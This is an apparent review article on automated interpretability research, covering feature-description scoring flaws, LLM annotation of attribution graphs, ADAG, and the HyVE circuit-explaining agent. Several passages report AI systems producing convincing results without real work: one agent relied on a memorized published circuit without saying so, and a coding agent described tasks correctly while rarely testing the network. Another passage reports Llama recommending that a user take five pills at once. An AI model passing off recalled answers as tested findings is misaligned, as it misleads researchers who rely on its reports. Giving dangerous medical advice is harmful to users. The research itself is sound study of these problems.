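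Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark. Averaged over active and inactive examples, the rule was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions. The database had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed some of them from the software's code. A second rule, which only counts the marks, does not depend on the uncertain part of this reconstruction and scored 96.9%.

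OpenAI's simulation data had a similar flaw. Its files list each unit's five most active texts first. On 400 units, a rule that predicts activity on the first five texts and none on the rest had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4.

These results do not show that the language models used such shortcuts. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts. In the few fuzzing examples where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the scorers rarely made the same mistake. Chen also used the commercial model Jev to rescore 49 features on text without the position clue. The average score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, but the features stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.73). Published comparisons between features may therefore be sound even where the scores are too high, although one scorer and 49 features are not enough to be confident of this.

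Chen's remedies take little work. Researchers can cut the texts at random points and place marks in inactive examples the same way as in active ones. They can also publish the score of the best rule that ignores the description, and test the scorer with descriptions that belong to other features. Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 with these shuffled descriptions, which is strong evidence that Jev had been using the real ones.

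Yes-or-no scoring also cannot test whether a description predicts how strongly a feature responds. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, instead gave the scorer three texts, one each with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank them. A random guess is right one time in six. They checked the test on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped medium and high activation. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Predicting activation in fixed steps did so for 67, and yes-or-no methods for at most 22.

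Zhang and Wang then applied the ordering test to hundreds of sparse autoencoders. They ranked each autoencoder's features by their average share of the total activation. The scorer got 61.8% of the orders right for the top quarter, compared with 64.1% for the rest. An average over all features therefore slightly overstates how well people can understand the ones that contribute most. The top quarter also had more near-duplicates.

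### Annotating attribution graphs

Unlike descriptions of single features, attribution graphs explain how a network combines features, but grouping and labelling the features in each graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to do this. The model described each feature from five example texts and from the tokens the feature made more or less likely. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the remaining features, and merged or dropped groups that were redundant or irrelevant.

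The team tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 cases, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". It missed the relevant features in two cases, and in the last case the trimmed graph contained none. Suppressing these groups in Gemma lowered the probability of the right answer, and strengthening them raised it. This is good evidence that the groups matter, but researchers already knew what to look for in this task. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to show the known steps.

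Patel and colleagues also compared the machine's groups with those that people had made for 15 graphs. Given a group's description, a language model had to find the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 81% of the time for the machine's groups and 67% for people's. This test favours the machine's groups, because GPT-5 mini had sorted the features by their descriptions, while people can also use other information, such as a feature's position in the graph. When the language model had to match groups to example texts instead, it scored about 82% for both.

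A graph with 40 to 80 features cost about 5 cents to annotate, and one with nearly 600 features cost about 60 cents, so the team could annotate graphs without first knowing whether they would be interesting. It annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, which would have taken a researcher at least 1,000 hours. GPT-5.4 rated the results, and people reviewed the top ten and found two interesting. In one, Gemma was completing a sentence about a highway that begins to follow "the North". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", having apparently planned the river's name.

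Reviewing ten graphs led to two discoveries, which is a good use of people's time. But the team didn't review the other 990, so nobody knows how many interesting graphs GPT-5.4 rejected. Reviewing a random sample of those 990 would give an estimate.

### ADAG and the five pills

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, grouped units by their behaviour instead of their descriptions. For each unit, the software calculates how much each earlier token contributed to its activation and how much the unit contributed to each likely next token. It then compares two units on both lists:

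similarity = 2AB / (A + B)

A is the similarity of the two units' inputs and B is the similarity of their effects, with negative values counted as zero. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.1, the result is 0.18, well below the ordinary average of 0.5. Units therefore share a group only if they respond to similar tokens and have similar effects.

After an algorithm forms the groups, language models write several descriptions of each one and keep those with the best simulation scores. On eight groups that researchers selected by hand, the models' descriptions of the inputs scored 0.77 and an expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of the effects, the models' scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. The models had an advantage because they could submit the best of 20 attempts, as measured by the same score.

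ADAG also reproduced the earlier findings about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. When the team switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%.

Arora and colleagues then used it on a safety problem. In one prompt, a user in a hurry complains about the assistant's "ridiculous" advice and asks what to do with five leftover pills. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. ADAG compared the network's activity on more than 150 versions of this prompt and sorted the units into 20 groups. The team then changed the activity of each group and had a language model judge 50 answers:

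| Group of units | Harmful answers when switched off | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to "pills" and favours a safe answer | 88% | 20% |
| Responds to "ridiculous" | 12% | 90% |

Without any change, 28% of the answers were harmful. The experiment shows that the complaint about ridiculous advice makes dangerous answers more likely. A physician reading the prompt would have had little reason to suspect this. The 88% figure is less clear because switching off the first group also made about a fifth of the answers incoherent.

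### HyVE's loop

ADAG runs the same steps every time, whereas an agent can choose its next experiment based on the last result. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE. It starts with a circuit that another method has already found and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and studies one part of the circuit at a time:

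1. It writes and runs code to observe the part, for example by recording what an attention head attends to.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about the part's job.
3. It plans an experiment, such as activation patching, and states which result would support or refute the hypothesis.
4. It runs the experiment. If the result refutes the hypothesis, it proposes another one, up to a total of three.
5. After studying every part, it gives each one a role tag and a short description, and describes what the whole circuit does.

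One of the test networks calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HyVE found that a block of units in the first layer behaved differently on "x" and generated the hypothesis that the block detects "x". To test this, it replaced the block's activity on "x" with its activity on another letter. If the hypothesis is correct, doing this for the second token should change all three outputs to 0, as if the input contained no "x".

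Khan and colleagues knew the right answer because this network came from a program. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from short programs and then retrained to have more natural weights while keeping the same structure. The team traced each of the circuits' 163 parts back to a line of the program and wrote down its job. These results show how HyVE did with four different language models:

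| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of part descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Quality of experiment plans, from 0 to 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Assigning role tags is the easiest of these tests, because there are only five tags and always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions of parts better measure whether HyVE explained the circuit correctly, and their best score was only 0.59.

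### Where the agent goes wrong

HyVE failed more often at testing hypotheses than at forming them. People checked its hypotheses for 17 parts and found that those from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini almost always followed from the observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. In one case, HyVE guessed that a part detects spam by combining information from earlier words. The planned experiment could show whether the part mattered for detecting spam, but not whether it combined information from earlier words.

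Leaving out the experiments lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the language model. The loss is modest because an agent can often guess the task from the example inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues saw this when they gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It changed a part's activity to test the effect in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. It still described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, so a correct description is weak evidence that an agent has examined the network.

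The team also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. It has ten parts, including some that seem important but have little effect on the answer. Three people rated the descriptions:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's result is encouraging because this network learned the task from ordinary text, without a circuit built in advance. Gemini had described the small circuits best but did worst here, because it often treated a part whose activity matched the answer as having helped to produce it. One circuit is too little evidence to rank the models, but it shows that good results on small artificial circuits do not guarantee good results on a real one.

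### Recalling a published circuit

Khan and colleagues excluded two circuits for the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John" because an agent might have memorized the published account. Haklay and colleagues had found that this happens with a similar agent, built with Claude Opus 4.1, which they compared with published circuit studies. When they asked Claude about the "Mary" and "John" circuit without any experiments, it listed individual attention heads and their roles. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers, had also memorized the circuit. For the task of tracking which object is in which box, Claude could guess an explanation close to the published one.

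The agent's answers did not make this obvious. It never mentioned that it recognised the task, usually used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes. To find out how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled data into its experimental results:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy barely fell until α passed 0.7, then dropped sharply. An agent that relied only on memory would have kept its accuracy at every noise level, so the experiments mattered. The agent may have stayed accurate at lower levels because it relied on memory, or because it could still detect the real pattern despite the noise.

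Letting the agent choose its own experiments brought no clear benefit in this comparison. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls for each part, but its explanations matched the published ones about as well as those from a single request to Claude with a fixed set of results. The published explanations can be wrong, and Haklay and colleagues point out that comparing final answers gives an agent no credit for testing its ideas on new examples.

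They therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. Software can measure the change for every pair of heads and check whether an agent has grouped similar heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The test separates sensible groups from random ones, but it does not show whether the agent has described a group correctly.

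*Mechanist* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which one agent runs the experiments, a second checks them, and GPT-5.4 reviews the work independently. A third agent then decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. These checks could catch faulty code and incomplete plans, but they are less likely to catch a mistake that all the language models share. Barez and colleagues warn that a systematic error in an automated system can affect every feature it describes.

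### The work left for people

People still decide what to investigate. Researchers chose the pill prompt and the number of groups for ADAG, and Patel and colleagues wrote the criteria for an interesting graph. HyVE needs someone to specify a behaviour and supply a circuit.

People also have to work out the correct answers used to test these systems. Khan and colleagues labelled all 163 parts by hand. The Llama circuit did not come from a program, so they had to run their own experiments to find out what each of its ten parts does.

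Language models that score descriptions also need to be checked against people. Two models scored HyVE's descriptions, and the team kept the lower score. Two people then rated 68 of the same descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Agreement between the machine and human scores was 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 between the two people. At an assumed 5 minutes per description, the check took the two raters about 11 hours combined. The result justifies using these models as judges on small circuits, but a hospital would need a new check with physicians before trusting them to score descriptions of medical features.

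Once a system is in use, people have to review its output. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts check a random sample, such as 5% of all explanations, along with those that automated tests have flagged. The experts should not know which explanations were flagged, so that a flag does not influence their judgement. If each check takes one minute, 5% of a million descriptions would take 833 hours, and 5% of 30 million would take 25,000 hours. A fixed sample of a few hundred would be enough to estimate the overall error rate and would leave more time for the flagged cases.

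Reviewers need to see the experiments as well as the descriptions. When HyVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its last hypothesis as a tentative explanation, and a reviewer who sees only the description could mistake it for a tested result. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible.
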